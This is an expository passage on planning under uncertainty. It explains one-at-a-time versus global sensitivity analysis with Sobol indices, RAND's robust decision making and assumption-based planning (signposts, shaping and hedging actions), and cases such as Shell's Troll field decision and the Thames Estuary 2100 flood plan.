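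Analysts often draw the results as a tornado diagram, which has a bar for each input, with the longest at the top. Each bar usually comes from two runs, one at each end of the input's range, so it can miss what happens in between. A factory might lose money when orders are low, because machines stand idle, and lose about as much when orders are high, because it pays overtime. The bar for orders would be very short, so a reader would think orders hardly mattered. A spider diagram avoids this by plotting more points, but it changes every input by the same percentages, even though a 20 per cent change within three years is ordinary for the price of oil and would be extraordinary for a country's population.

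Changing two inputs together is better, and it gives a break-even line instead of a break-even value. For the factory, the line is 4q = r, and rebuilding is the better choice on one side of it. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found diagrams like this in several papers on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs, and drawing all 45 diagrams would still miss failures that occur only when three inputs change together.

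### Changing everything at once

Changing one input at a time explores a rapidly shrinking share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* with a cube whose three dimensions are three inputs, so that each point inside it is a combination of their values. An analyst who changes one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tried lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which takes up about half its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent share is 0.25 per cent.

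The unexplored 99.75 per cent may contain nothing surprising. If the model is linear, the analyst could have worked out all of its results from the centre. But few modellers can show that their model is linear, and a plan's worst combinations of inputs tend to be in the corners.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges. The analyst runs the model many times, perhaps thousands, with a random or evenly spread combination of values each time. The first step is to measure the spread of outcomes, which Saltelli and colleagues call uncertainty analysis. Over the factory's ranges, rebuilding loses money in one combination out of 48. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which inputs cause the spread.

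A common way to divide up the responsibility uses indices that bear the name of the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. They measure spread by variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is:

Sᵢ = V( E(Y | Xᵢ) ) / V(Y)

To calculate Sᵢ, planners fix the input Xᵢ at one value, average Y while all the other inputs vary, and repeat this for other values of Xᵢ. Sᵢ is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of Y. If the inputs are independent, it is the share of the variance that planners could expect to remove by learning the true value of Xᵢ. A planner with money to investigate only one assumption would therefore choose the one with the highest Sᵢ.

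The total index also counts what Xᵢ does in combination with other inputs:

Tᵢ = E( V(Y | X₋ᵢ) ) / V(Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. This time the analyst fixes these other inputs, measures how much Y varies as Xᵢ changes, and averages the result over many settings of the other inputs. If Tᵢ is zero, Xᵢ makes no difference anywhere in the ranges the analyst tried, and planners can drop it from their list.

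### Two inputs that seem not to matter

The difference between the two indices is clearest in the one-line model Y = X₁ × X₂, where each input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A trader's profit works roughly this way if X₁ is the size of the bet, negative when the trader is betting on a fall, and X₂ is the change in price.

One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis can miss the effect of inputs that act together. A trader's profit or loss, Y, depends on the size of the bet, X₁, and the change in price, X₂. From a baseline where both are zero, changing only the bet leaves Y at 0 because the price hasn't moved, and changing only the price leaves Y at 0 because there is no bet. A tornado diagram would show two bars of no length, even though the trader can win or lose everything when both change.

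The indices take a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1/3. The mean of Y is therefore 0, and its variance is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
2. Fix X₁ at any value a. The average of Y is a times the mean of X₂, which is a × 0 = 0. The average is the same for every a, so it has no variance and S₁ = 0. By symmetry, S₂ = 0.
3. Fix X₂ at any value b. Y is now b times X₁, which has a variance of b²/3. The average of b² is 1/3, so the average variance is 1/9. Dividing by V(Y), also 1/9, gives T₁ = 1. By symmetry, T₂ = 1.

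The first-order indices are correct for what they measure. If a trader learned only the price movement, and the bet remained random, the expected variance of the profit would not fall. But an analyst who used these indices to shorten a list of assumptions would cross off the only two that matter. The total indices add up to 2 because each one counts the full effect that the two inputs produce together.

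The one-at-a-time analyst would have reached a different answer from a different baseline. With X₂ at 0.5, changing X₁ moves Y from −0.5 to 0.5. Analysts usually take the expected future as their baseline, so their conclusions about which assumptions matter can depend on the forecast they were trying to test.

### What the indices need from planners

Global methods require someone to specify how far each input could range and how likely the values are. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that methods that examine only one point don't need this information but are less useful. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, tried a variety of global methods on three simulators. The methods mostly ranked the inputs similarly, and the Sobol indices were easy to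 interpret, but specifying the ranges was a particularly critical step for all of them.

The factory example shows how much the choice of ranges can matter. With sales between 2 and 3 million and interest between 3 and 9 per cent, interest accounts for 69 per cent of the variance in D and sales for 31 per cent. If the managers widen the range for sales to between 1.5 and 3.5 million, sales account for 64 per cent and interest for 36 per cent. The shares change only because the managers are less sure how much they will sell, since the factory and the loan are the same.

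The choice of which result to analyse also matters. If the managers had analysed the company's total profit instead of the advantage of rebuilding, sales would probably have dominated, because the company earns more in either factory when it sells more. But much of that effect is common to both plans, so it does not help in choosing between them. Saltelli and colleagues advise focusing the analysis on the question the model is meant to answer. For a planner, that is usually the difference between two plans, or whether a plan meets its goal.

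The usual calculations also assume that the inputs are independent. Sales and interest rates probably aren't, since customers tend to buy less when borrowing is expensive. That would make the losing corner of the table, with low sales and high interest, more likely than one in 48. Kozlova and Yeomans list newer ways of calculating the indices that work with dependent inputs, but the planners still have to know or guess how the inputs depend on one another.

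### How often analysts use the weaker method

Saltelli and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2017 about models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. They read 324 papers and kept 280. Of these, 34 per cent varied one input at a time and 41 per cent used a global method. The other 25 per cent used an unclear method or contained no sensitivity analysis. Only 7 per cent of the models were definitely linear, and 61 per cent were definitely nonlinear. In business, management and accounting, the field closest to company planning, about a fifth of the papers used global methods.

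Their overall estimate varies. The abstract says 42 per cent of papers fail to explore the inputs properly, while the conclusion gives "up to 65%", and over 20 per cent even if every model of unclear linearity is assumed to be linear. The range is wide because readers often can't tell from a paper what its authors did. The 34 per cent is probably the safest figure, because it is just the share of papers that used the method, although some of their models may have been linear.

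An earlier survey gave a much worse picture, but its estimate of inadequate analyses is almost certainly too high. Ferretti, Saltelli and Tarantola (2016), in *Trends in sensitivity analysis practice in the last decade*, searched a large database and found that one-at-a-time analysis was still the most common method, though the use of global methods was clearly growing. Saltelli's summary for his university, UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), apparently put the share of inadequate analyses in 2014 at 96%. The search recognised a global analysis only if the paper named a known technique, so it missed simpler ones, and it counted many papers that used "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their later paper.

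Kozlova and Yeomans found less progress in real options, a field that deals with uncertainty about the future. Of the 131 papers they reviewed, 66 per cent varied one input at a time, 22 per cent varied two, and only four papers used global methods. Two-thirds tested between two and five inputs. The sample makes the field look better than it is, because it includes only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, and most papers on real options don't.

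Analysts have some good reasons to change one input at a time. If the result changes, they know which input caused it, and a model is less likely to crash when most of its inputs stay fixed. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that analysts may also prefer this method because an honest global analysis, which varies all the inputs together, may produce an embarrassingly wide range of outcomes. A sponsor who has already chosen a project may not want to hear that it could lose a great deal of money.

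### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Planners often can't supply the probabilities needed to calculate the indices. In a 2012 review of RAND's work on planning under uncertainty, Paul K. Davis calls this situation deep uncertainty, in which people do not know with confidence which model describes the problem, how probable the various inputs are, or how to value the outcomes.

Robust decision making is RAND's method for these conditions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes it as combining decision analysis, assumption-based planning, scenarios and exploratory modelling. Planners still start from a plan and look for futures that would make it fail, but they use a computer for much of the search.

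Exploratory modelling grew out of an argument at RAND. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force began the long voyage to retake them. People who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war during the voyage. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what insight was worth if it came from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

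In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, distinguished models that try to gather everything known into a stand-in for the real world from exploratory models, which only work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions. Planners learn very little from one run of an exploratory model, but from thousands of runs they can learn under which assumptions a plan works. The British could not have used a simulation to predict the war, but they might have learned from one which mix of ships and aircraft held up best across its possible courses.

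Analysts then look for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails, a search called scenario discovery. Suppose they run the factory plan through 4,800 futures spread evenly over the ranges for sales and interest, and rebuilding loses in about 100 of them. To summarize these failures, an algorithm looks for limits on a few inputs that include most of the failures and few of the other futures.

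Analysts judge a description of the futures in which a plan fails by its coverage, the share of all failures it includes, and its density, the share of its futures that are failures. "Sales below 2.25 million and interest above 8 per cent" fits about 200 futures, including all 100 in which rebuilding loses, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its density about 50 per cent. "Sales below 2.125 million and interest above 8.5 per cent" fits about 50 futures, all of them failures, so its density is 100 per cent but its coverage only about 50 per cent. A manager who wants an early warning would use the first description, and one who would act only on a near certainty would use the second.

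A manager could see all this on a graph if the model had only two inputs. In a model with 20, the search also shows which two or three are needed to describe when the plan fails. It can find assumptions that defeat the plan only when they fail together, which RAND's negation test misses. The analysts don't have to estimate how likely each future is.

### A water plan in Southern California

RAND's researchers applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to 800,000 people east of Los Angeles and thought it might have to serve 300,000 more by 2025. About 56 per cent of its water came from underground, 32 per cent from imports, 8 per cent from streams and other surface sources, 2 per cent from desalting and 1 per cent from recycling. Like most such plans at the time, the agency's 20-year plan, written in 2005, did not formally consider climate change.

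The researchers first agreed with the agency on the uncertainties outside its control, the actions it could take, the measures of success, and the relationships connecting them. The researchers then built a computer model of the region's water supply and demand that was consistent with the agency's plans and assumptions but could also simulate different plausible climate trends.

Next they ran the 2005 plan through a large number of futures and added up what it would cost in each, counting both the cost of providing water and the cost of running short. Some futures were much more expensive than others. Scenario discovery picked out the conditions behind the high costs:

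- Rainfall declines a lot.
- Climate change cuts the supply of imported water by more than the agency expected.
- Less of the rain that does fall seeps down into the groundwater.

The plan assumed that the rain would hold up, that the imports would arrive, and that the groundwater would keep refilling. Groundwater and imports together made up 88 per cent of the supply, so in hindsight it is clear why the plan depended on all three assumptions. People tend to take the one about seepage for granted, because a planner worried about drought naturally thinks about how much rain falls and not about where it goes.

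The researchers compared the 2005 plan with nine adaptive strategies, in which the agency would watch its supplies and act if shortages were coming. Making the existing plan adaptive removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. A strategy that also expanded underground storage and recycling sooner removed more than 80 per cent.

These percentages are shares of the futures in a model, not probabilities, and they would have been different if the researchers had included more or fewer dry futures. The comparison between strategies is probably more reliable than the figures, because every strategy was tested against the same futures. RAND's brief reports that the agency found the analysis very helpful, though that is RAND's own account.

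A much larger supplier, the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, later used the method on a 25-year plan. According to *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, analysts ran the district's main planning model over many thousands of combinations of assumptions.

### Premises built into the model

Sensitivity analysis can vary only a model's inputs. An analyst could run the dinner model a million times without learning that the guest is allergic to seafood. The factory model assumes that customers care about price, that the saving is $4 a unit however many units the company makes, and that the competitor will not respond. None of these assumptions is an input, so no Sobol index measures its effect.

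Saltelli and colleagues warn that a sensitivity analysis leaves out the uncertainty in any assumption the analyst doesn't vary, including the structure of the model. They quote Pilkey and Pilkey-Jarvis, who point out that such an analysis measures the sensitivity of a parameter in the equation and not in nature. Even when the analyst varies an assumption, the analysis can miss its uncertainty if the range is wrong. The safety model for the planned radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models and relied on water seeping down through the rock very slowly. Investigators later produced evidence, which other scientists disputed, that could have raised the estimated seepage rate ten-thousandfold. Varying the original estimate modestly would not have covered that possibility.

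People can also forget assumptions they once stated after building them into a model. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, observes that modellers openly adopt some assumptions to make the computation manageable. Over time these become implicit, even to the people who understand the model best, and the officials who use the results are even less likely to notice them. Dewar saw the same thing happen to successful strategies, but a model's premises are harder to see because they are in code that few people read.

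Exploratory modellers can test a structural premise by turning it into an input. They can add a switch to the factory model so that customers choose by price when it is off and by speed of delivery when it is on. The switch then varies from run to run, as the interest rate does, and modellers can use scenario discovery to find, for example, that the plan fails whenever the switch is on. Modellers who can't agree on one structure can run several models side by side. Davis counts not knowing the right model as part of deep uncertainty, so in principle the method covers structural premises.

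Analysts seem to test the options in a plan much less often than they vary its numbers. Only three of the 131 papers that Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed tested the real option itself, for example by changing how far the company could expand, although the option is the subject of such a model. Kozlova and Yeomans suggest building models with several options and switching these on and off at random during the runs.

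Someone also has to think of adding a switch. In robust decision making, people can do this at the framing stage, when they list the uncertainties, and again at the end, when they can add new futures and start over. How much this helps depends on who takes part. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that a small group of the district's water planners and RAND researchers did the framing as an internal study. They knew the subject well, but such a group could easily share a premise that a farmer or a city official would have questioned.

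Running a model across a wide range of inputs sometimes exposes a premise nobody had questioned. Saltelli and colleagues say that modellers rarely complete a global analysis without finding errors, because unusual combinations of inputs cause problems that did not appear in the expected case. An analyst may also find that the result depends heavily on an input everybody thought trivial, look into it, and discover a mistake in the reasoning. But this only catches premises that produce odd results. The factory model gives sensible results throughout, and would still do so if customers cared only about delivery.

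For models that inform public policy, Saltelli and colleagues recommend examining more than the inputs. Their seven-point checklist, called sensitivity auditing, covers how the modellers produced the model and its uncertainties, including whether anyone exaggerated or understated the uncertainties to get a convenient answer. The European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment also recommend it. Sensitivity auditing is closer to RAND's method of reading documents and questioning authors than to computer analysis.

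## Watching, protecting and preparing for the failure of assumptions

After the sorting, planners have a short list of assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In the last three steps of assumption-based planning, they choose signposts for each one, which warn that the assumption is weakening. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if they would prefer that, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway. Planners can take these steps in any order, since each needs only the list and the ways each assumption could fail.

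The dinner on the patio depends on dry weather. Dewar suggests using Friday morning's forecast as a signpost. If it predicts rain that evening, the host can postpone the dinner or try to move it indoors. The host can't change the weather, so no shaping action is possible. Reserving an indoor table in advance would be a hedging action.

### Signs that are clear and hard to fake

RAND defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Dewar and colleagues think "clearly" is the hardest part of this definition to satisfy. People who see the sign must agree on what it means, and it must not have been staged to mislead them. For example, an enemy may send false messages, or a buyer may insist that an offer is final when it isn't. Planners should therefore prefer signs that are hard to fake, though Dewar and colleagues expect ambiguity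 to be a more common problem than deception.

Planners can calculate a threshold. In the factory example, rebuilding is no longer worthwhile once the interest rate reaches 10 per cent, if sales are as expected. Managers who have not yet signed the loan could set a signpost at 8 per cent to give themselves some time to reconsider.

The Army found some signposts much easier to define than others. Its Training and Doctrine Command held a three-day workshop on four imagined worlds, each of which broke one of the vulnerable Army 21 assumptions. In one world, other countries had acquired technology that defeated America's long-range weapons. The signposts were fairly clear: a country demonstrates such a technology, puts it into service, or spreads it to others. Planners also know roughly how long a weapon takes to go from demonstration into service, so after a demonstration they can estimate when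 the assumption will fail.

The participants added another signpost, a war in which the American weapons plainly didn't work. That signpost would be unambiguous but would come very late. Dewar and colleagues compare it with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which anti-tank weapons came as a surprise, and conclude that the Army should start some hedging actions immediately.

In another world, the Army no longer played a primary role in global stability because the United Nations had taken over as policeman. Nobody has much reason to fake a UN intervention, so an intervention would be a genuine sign. But one wouldn't show that the UN had taken over, and Dewar and colleagues don't think seven in the next seven conflicts would settle it either. UN troops had recently gone to Croatia, but that was weak evidence because the struggle was within a country. The participants also listed domestic signs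 that the Army might turn inward, such as a worsening economy or violent unrest. Despite a concerted effort, they found no single event that would clearly show that this world had arrived.

In such cases, RAND advises planners to count each intervention as corroborating evidence, count evidence on the other side too, and use judgment about the total. Planners can make that judgment more explicit with rough numbers. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the UN is taking over, and they expect it to step into 60 per cent of new conflicts if it is and 30 per cent if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each intervention doubles them, and each conflict the UN stays out of multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Three interventions in four conflicts raise the probability to about 34 per cent, and seven in seven raise it to about 93 per cent.

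These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the conflicts as independent. Planners who disagree about the UN could still use it to find out whether they disagree about the starting probability or about how much they can learn from an intervention.

One event can bear on many assumptions. In 1985, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, the location of bases, and the future of NATO. An assumption may also need several signposts, because it can fail in several ways. Planners may start watching for some signposts only after another has appeared.

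Planners may not be the right people to monitor their plan's assumptions. Army doctrine writers, for example, depend on assumptions about foreign weapons that intelligence agencies are better placed to monitor. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name a suitable organisation to watch each signpost and check that it can do so.

### The Greening of Russia

Royal Dutch/Shell's planners had more success with a political signpost. Dewar and colleagues take the story from Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning there in the 1980s. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas from the Troll field off Norway. One assumption behind the project was that the price of gas would stay where it had been for nearly ten years.

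European countries had informally agreed to open no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil markets to the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worried that if relations improved and the Europeans dropped this limit, cheap Soviet gas could bring the price down sharply.

The planners then asked how relations might improve. They thought Soviet leaders could loosen political control only with a justification like Lenin's for his New Economic Policy in the 1920s, which he adopted to calm massive unrest over food rationing. They wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and politics and opened up to the West, and the 35 per cent limit ended. They identified several people who might lead such a movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and economists who might advise it, including Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev, by then in power, brought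 Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

This signpost meets both of RAND's demands fairly well. An appointment is public, and no government would choose its economic adviser to mislead a gas company. It was informative to Shell because the planners had already worked out what a reformer in Moscow might mean for the price of gas. But several uncertain steps lay between a reformer's appointment and a change in the price, and in 1993 RAND could still write only that the limit looked likely to fall. Schwartz was also involved in the success he describes. The planners had several other names on their list, and it is hard to judge their foresight without knowing who the others were.

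### Deciding whether to intervene

A shaping action is something an organisation does in the current planning cycle to control whether an assumption fails. Planners decide whether they would welcome the failure, work out how much control they have, and then choose what to do.

People often don't ask whether they would welcome the failure of an assumption, because an organisation usually has a lot invested in its assumptions. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a military plan that assumes the enemy will attack along a particular route. While preparing for a second route, the planners find a way to make that route much worse for the attacker. They would now like their original assumption to fail, and might try to make the second route look attractive.

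The Army's workshop groups had trouble agreeing whether their imagined worlds were good or bad for the Army. In the world where the UN had taken over, the Army had a minor role overseas and a small share of the budget, but the participants eventually preferred it to the world they lived in. They therefore identified shaping actions to bring it about, though the Army had very little control over whether it would happen.

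Nobody in the Army wanted its long-range weapons to become ineffective, and this was easier to influence. The main shaping action was to fund enough research on ways to defeat precision guidance and stealth, and on ways to overcome those defences. Dewar and colleagues admit that this is somewhat obvious, but they think the exercise was still useful because it connected the research budget to the doctrine that depended on it.

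Whether an action counts as shaping or hedging can depend on how planners word the assumption. Shell feared that a collapse in the price of oil would force it to sell petrol for less, so it began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price. RAND calls this a shaping action because it would help keep Shell's petrol prices high. But if the assumption is that crude oil will stay expensive, the research was a hedge, because it would do nothing to keep up the price of crude. Similarly, the factory's managers can't keep interest rates stable, but they could hedge with a fixed-rate loan.

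### Planning inside the failure

A hedging action prepares an organisation for the failure of an assumption, which it may be unable to prevent. To find hedging actions, planners suppose that the assumption has already failed, as a premortem team supposes that its plan has. The premortem team then has to work out the cause, but the hedging planners already know which assumption failed and how.

RAND strongly recommends that planners build a fictional world around the failure of an assumption. Dewar and colleagues admit that their reasons come more from experience than from logic. They find that people plan more inventively, and more of them want to take part, when the situation is vivid. The world needs only the details that affect the response. If the Army wants to restore the effectiveness of its long-range weapons, planners have to specify the technology that defeated those weapons. If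 it wants to rewrite its doctrine, they can leave out most of the technical detail and concentrate on what it is like to fight without the weapons.

The planners then devise responses that suit that world and that the organisation could carry out. In the world where the UN kept the peace, the workshop participants divided the Army into three parts: a combat force of only three to five divisions for use abroad, a large body of reservists for assistance and training at home, and regular soldiers to train the reserves. Officers would rotate among the three.

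Finally, the planners list the main actions each response needs and pick out those the organisation should take now to keep that response possible. The host has to reserve the indoor table in advance, but can wait until the rain starts to ask the waiter to move the couple.

To prepare for the Greening of Russia, Shell worked harder to reduce the cost of the Troll platform. Unlike its competitors, it avoided putting too much money into new oil fields or paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. Shell also imagined a future in which investors traded oil as a commodity, and began designing a trading system. Such systems normally take years to build, and Shell's was running by the time the price collapsed.

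A cheaper platform would have been worth having whatever happened to gas prices, so Shell risked little by pursuing it. Declining to buy other companies was riskier, because Shell would have looked overcautious if oil had stayed expensive.

Hedging is the most laborious step, and planners can't work out a scenario for every possible failure, even when they treat each one separately. Dewar and colleagues recommend starting with the failures that take the least effort to plan for relative to their risk, and leaving the rest for later planning cycles. This uses planners' time efficiently, but a serious risk that is hard to think about could be put off repeatedly. To prevent this, the organisation could reserve some time in each cycle for one difficult case.

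RAND cites business experience that using more than six worlds is unwieldy and using fewer than three suggests a lack of imagination. An exercise meant to show how uncertain the future is might use a dozen or more.

### When to act

Taking every shaping and hedging action at once would usually be too expensive. Dewar and colleagues therefore ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners could foresee the failure, and how long the action would need to take effect. They use the answers in a logic tree.

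A planner first asks whether there will be a warning. If there will be, the planner waits only if the warning will come early enough to complete the action. If there will be no warning, the planner waits only if the organisation could act fast enough after the failure to do some good. Otherwise, the planner should consider acting now. The table applies this decision tree to the dinner, with invented circumstances.

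| Possible failure and response | Will there be a warning? | Will there be time to respond? | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains, so the couple postpones. | Yes, the morning forecast | Yes, it takes a phone call. | Waits |
| It rains, so the couple eats indoors. | Yes, the morning forecast | No, others will have taken the indoor tables. | Reserves a table now |
| The card machine is broken, so the host pays cash. | No | Yes, there is a cash machine next door. | Waits |
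| The guest is allergic to seafood, so they eat elsewhere. | No | No, everywhere else is full on a Friday night. | Asks the guest now |

The tree leaves out how soon the assumption could fail. RAND deals with this in an appendix by having planners work backwards from the earliest plausible date of failure. Suppose an assumption could not plausibly fail for 25 years and the hedge would take eight. A planner who expects no warning and follows the tree alone would consider hedging now, although the work need not begin for another 17 years. If the assumption could fail in 20 years and the hedge would take 20, the hedge has to begin today.

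Planners who reach the last possible date for starting a response without seeing a signpost should start anyway, and they need to have the money ready. In RAND's example from the early 1990s, an assumption might fail in 2000 and the response takes five years, so the organisation should already have put funds for it in its 1995 budget.

This calculation depends on an estimate of the earliest date of failure, which could be badly wrong. An Army planner who assumed in 1987 that the Soviet threat would last another 10 or 20 years would have postponed many hedges until it was too late.

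Hedging too early can also do harm. Dewar and colleagues compare it to meeting a wild animal, where holding your ground and looking fierce is the shaping action and backing away to get a head start is the hedge. Backing away may provoke the attack. They suggest an organisation may sometimes have to prepare hedges in absolute secrecy, or wait until the signposts show that its shaping actions are failing.

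Shaping actions can also come too early. If an American government had wanted the Soviet Union to break up, it might have established diplomatic relations with Latvia, but Dewar and colleagues think this might have been counterproductive before serious cracks had appeared in the union.

### A flood plan with movable dates

Some planners build signposts and responses into a plan from the beginning. In adaptive policymaking, officials adopt a policy together with measurements to watch, trigger values, and actions to take when a measurement reaches its trigger. In discovery-driven planning, a company lists what would have to be true for a new venture to earn enough, then checks these assumptions at milestones before spending more. Planners using adaptation pathways map several sequences of actions and mark the points where they could switch from one to another.

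The best-known example of adaptation pathways is London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100. The Environment Agency, the public body in charge of the plan, published it with its partners in 2012. London depends on river walls and the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river that was designed to last until 2030. According to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, the planners chose pathways because future water levels were deeply uncertain and the decisions were long-lived, expensive and hard to reverse.

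The Environment Agency checks every five years how the Thames estuary is changing and updates its plan for the estuary every ten. Its ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), uses ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency normally keeps the planned wall heights but builds the walls sooner. If projections change a great deal, it can switch to another pathway.

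Sea level is a good signpost because nobody can fake it and it changes slowly. At Southend, near the river's mouth, it rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. River flows also appear to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the agency can't yet tell whether the change will last. The agency planned to survey public attitudes to flooding, but cancelled the survey because of the coronavirus pandemic.

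The agency has set a limit of 50 Barrier closures a year on average, because frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and disrupt shipping. When the review appeared, the Barrier was almost 40 years old and nearing its 200th closure, an average of about five a year. If the agency waited for the fiftieth closure in a year, it would have no time to raise the walls upstream so that the Barrier could stay open on more tides. To get an earlier warning, it projects the height of future spring tides and estimates when closures will reach the limit.

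The table shows how the dates changed after the first full review, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
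| Time allowed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The agency moved the decision about the Barrier ten years earlier, to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It still needs the result by 2070, so it now allows 30 years between decision and completion instead of 20. It also found that planning the downstream defences would take two or three times as long as it had allowed. To finish that work by 2040, planning has to start by 2030 at the latest, and perhaps by 2025.

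So the time needed to respond was a vulnerable assumption. A planner who underestimates it when using RAND's logic tree will decide to wait when it is already time to act. Organisations can check their estimate more easily than they can predict the sea, for example by looking at how long similar projects took.

The agency has also kept all its options for the Barrier open. The original plan favoured two, upgrading the present barrier or building another at Long Reach, but the review found that the options were now much closer in cost and benefit. Flood storage and a new barrier at Gravesend Reach therefore remain possible, and the agency will reassess all the options by 2030. But such a plan can adapt only to changes that somebody is monitoring, and few organisations face a threat as easy to measure as a rising sea level.

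### Signposts as forecast questions

When no instrument such as a tide gauge can measure a signpost, planners can state it as a forecast question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. For example, the Army might have asked, "Will the UN send more than 10,000 soldiers to a war between two countries, without American ground troops, by the end of 1998?" Forecasters then estimate the probability and update it as news arrives, which may give planners some warning before the event.

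Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend that intelligence analysts add forecasting to structured techniques such as scenario planning and red teams, without replacing them. They believe this would make analysis more rigorous and help analysts express uncertainty better. Signposts are a natural place to try the combination, because planners already know which assumption each forecasting question concerns.

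*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) describes a similar procedure, which RAND developed with Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Participants write scenarios, identify the forces that drive them, and look for observable signals of each force. They turn the signals into questions and keep those whose answers would be most useful for the decision. They then add forecasters' probabilities and reasons to the scenarios, and reconsider the scenarios when an answer is surprising or contradicts a key assumption.

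Estimating the probability that an assumption will fail also helps an organisation decide when to hedge. If a hedge costs a quarter of what it would save, it is worth taking once the chance of failure is above 25 per cent, assuming the organisation can't wait any longer. In the invented UN example, three interventions in four conflicts would justify that hedge, even though they are not a clear signal.

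However, a precise question can miss what planners want to know. If the UN sent 9,000 soldiers, or took over peacekeeping through regional armies, the answer would be "no" even though the Army's assumption was failing. Planners can reduce this risk by asking several questions about each assumption. Deception can also fool forecasters who rely on public information, since they see the same false signals as everybody else.

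Getting officials to use the forecasts may be harder than producing them. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found that American agencies had struggled to work crowd forecasts into their analysis systematically. One difficulty, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, is that some analysts love the details of individual questions while senior officials want the broad picture. Planners could make a forecast easier to use by agreeing beforehand who will receive it and what probability would make that person start the hedge.

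## What the record shows

Planners seldom find out how well they did as clearly as forecasters do when their questions close. The Army 21 exercise looked 25 to 30 years ahead, but long before that period ended, the Army had replaced the doctrine RAND studied. The evidence on whether the methods work comes from users' opinions, reviews of what intelligence agencies wrote, and a few experiments, most of them small.

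### RAND's evidence for its own method

In RAND's 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues admit that short-term results cannot prove that a planning method works, because luck can make bad planning succeed or good planning fail. They settle for asking whether planners find the method useful.

Assumption-based planning does reasonably well on that test. The Army returned to RAND for Force XXI in 1995, and by 2002 Dewar could list a wide range of other users. But planners who have worked on an exercise for weeks have some reason to think it was worthwhile. The evidence also comes from the method's developers, who worked at a research centre that RAND runs for the Army. They may be right, but they were unlikely to look for users who had given up on the method.

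Dewar's two best cases, the Army's long-range weapons and the manufacturer that expected the boom to last, show that RAND's team could find an unstated assumption that mattered. It is harder to tell what the organisations gained. After RAND pointed out in 1987 that the Army was relying on its lead in long-range weapons, the Army changed its doctrine, and by 2002 Dewar thought the lead was more secure. The warning may have helped, but the lead may never have been in much danger, or the Army's own staff might have noticed the problem a year later. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) describes the same difficulty for intelligence agencies, whose predictions can affect whether the predicted events happen.

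RAND warned the manufacturer late in 2000, too late for the company to benefit fully. Readers also don't know how many other clients RAND warned about assumptions that turned out to be correct. The National Research Council cautions against giving investment advisers too much credit for predicting a crash without counting the crashes they predicted that never came.

A comparison would help with some of this. Two teams could review the same plan for the same number of hours, one using RAND's five steps and the other reading and arguing as it saw fit. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people who used it. Dewar and his colleagues were experienced defence analysts who would probably have noticed a good deal with any method or none.

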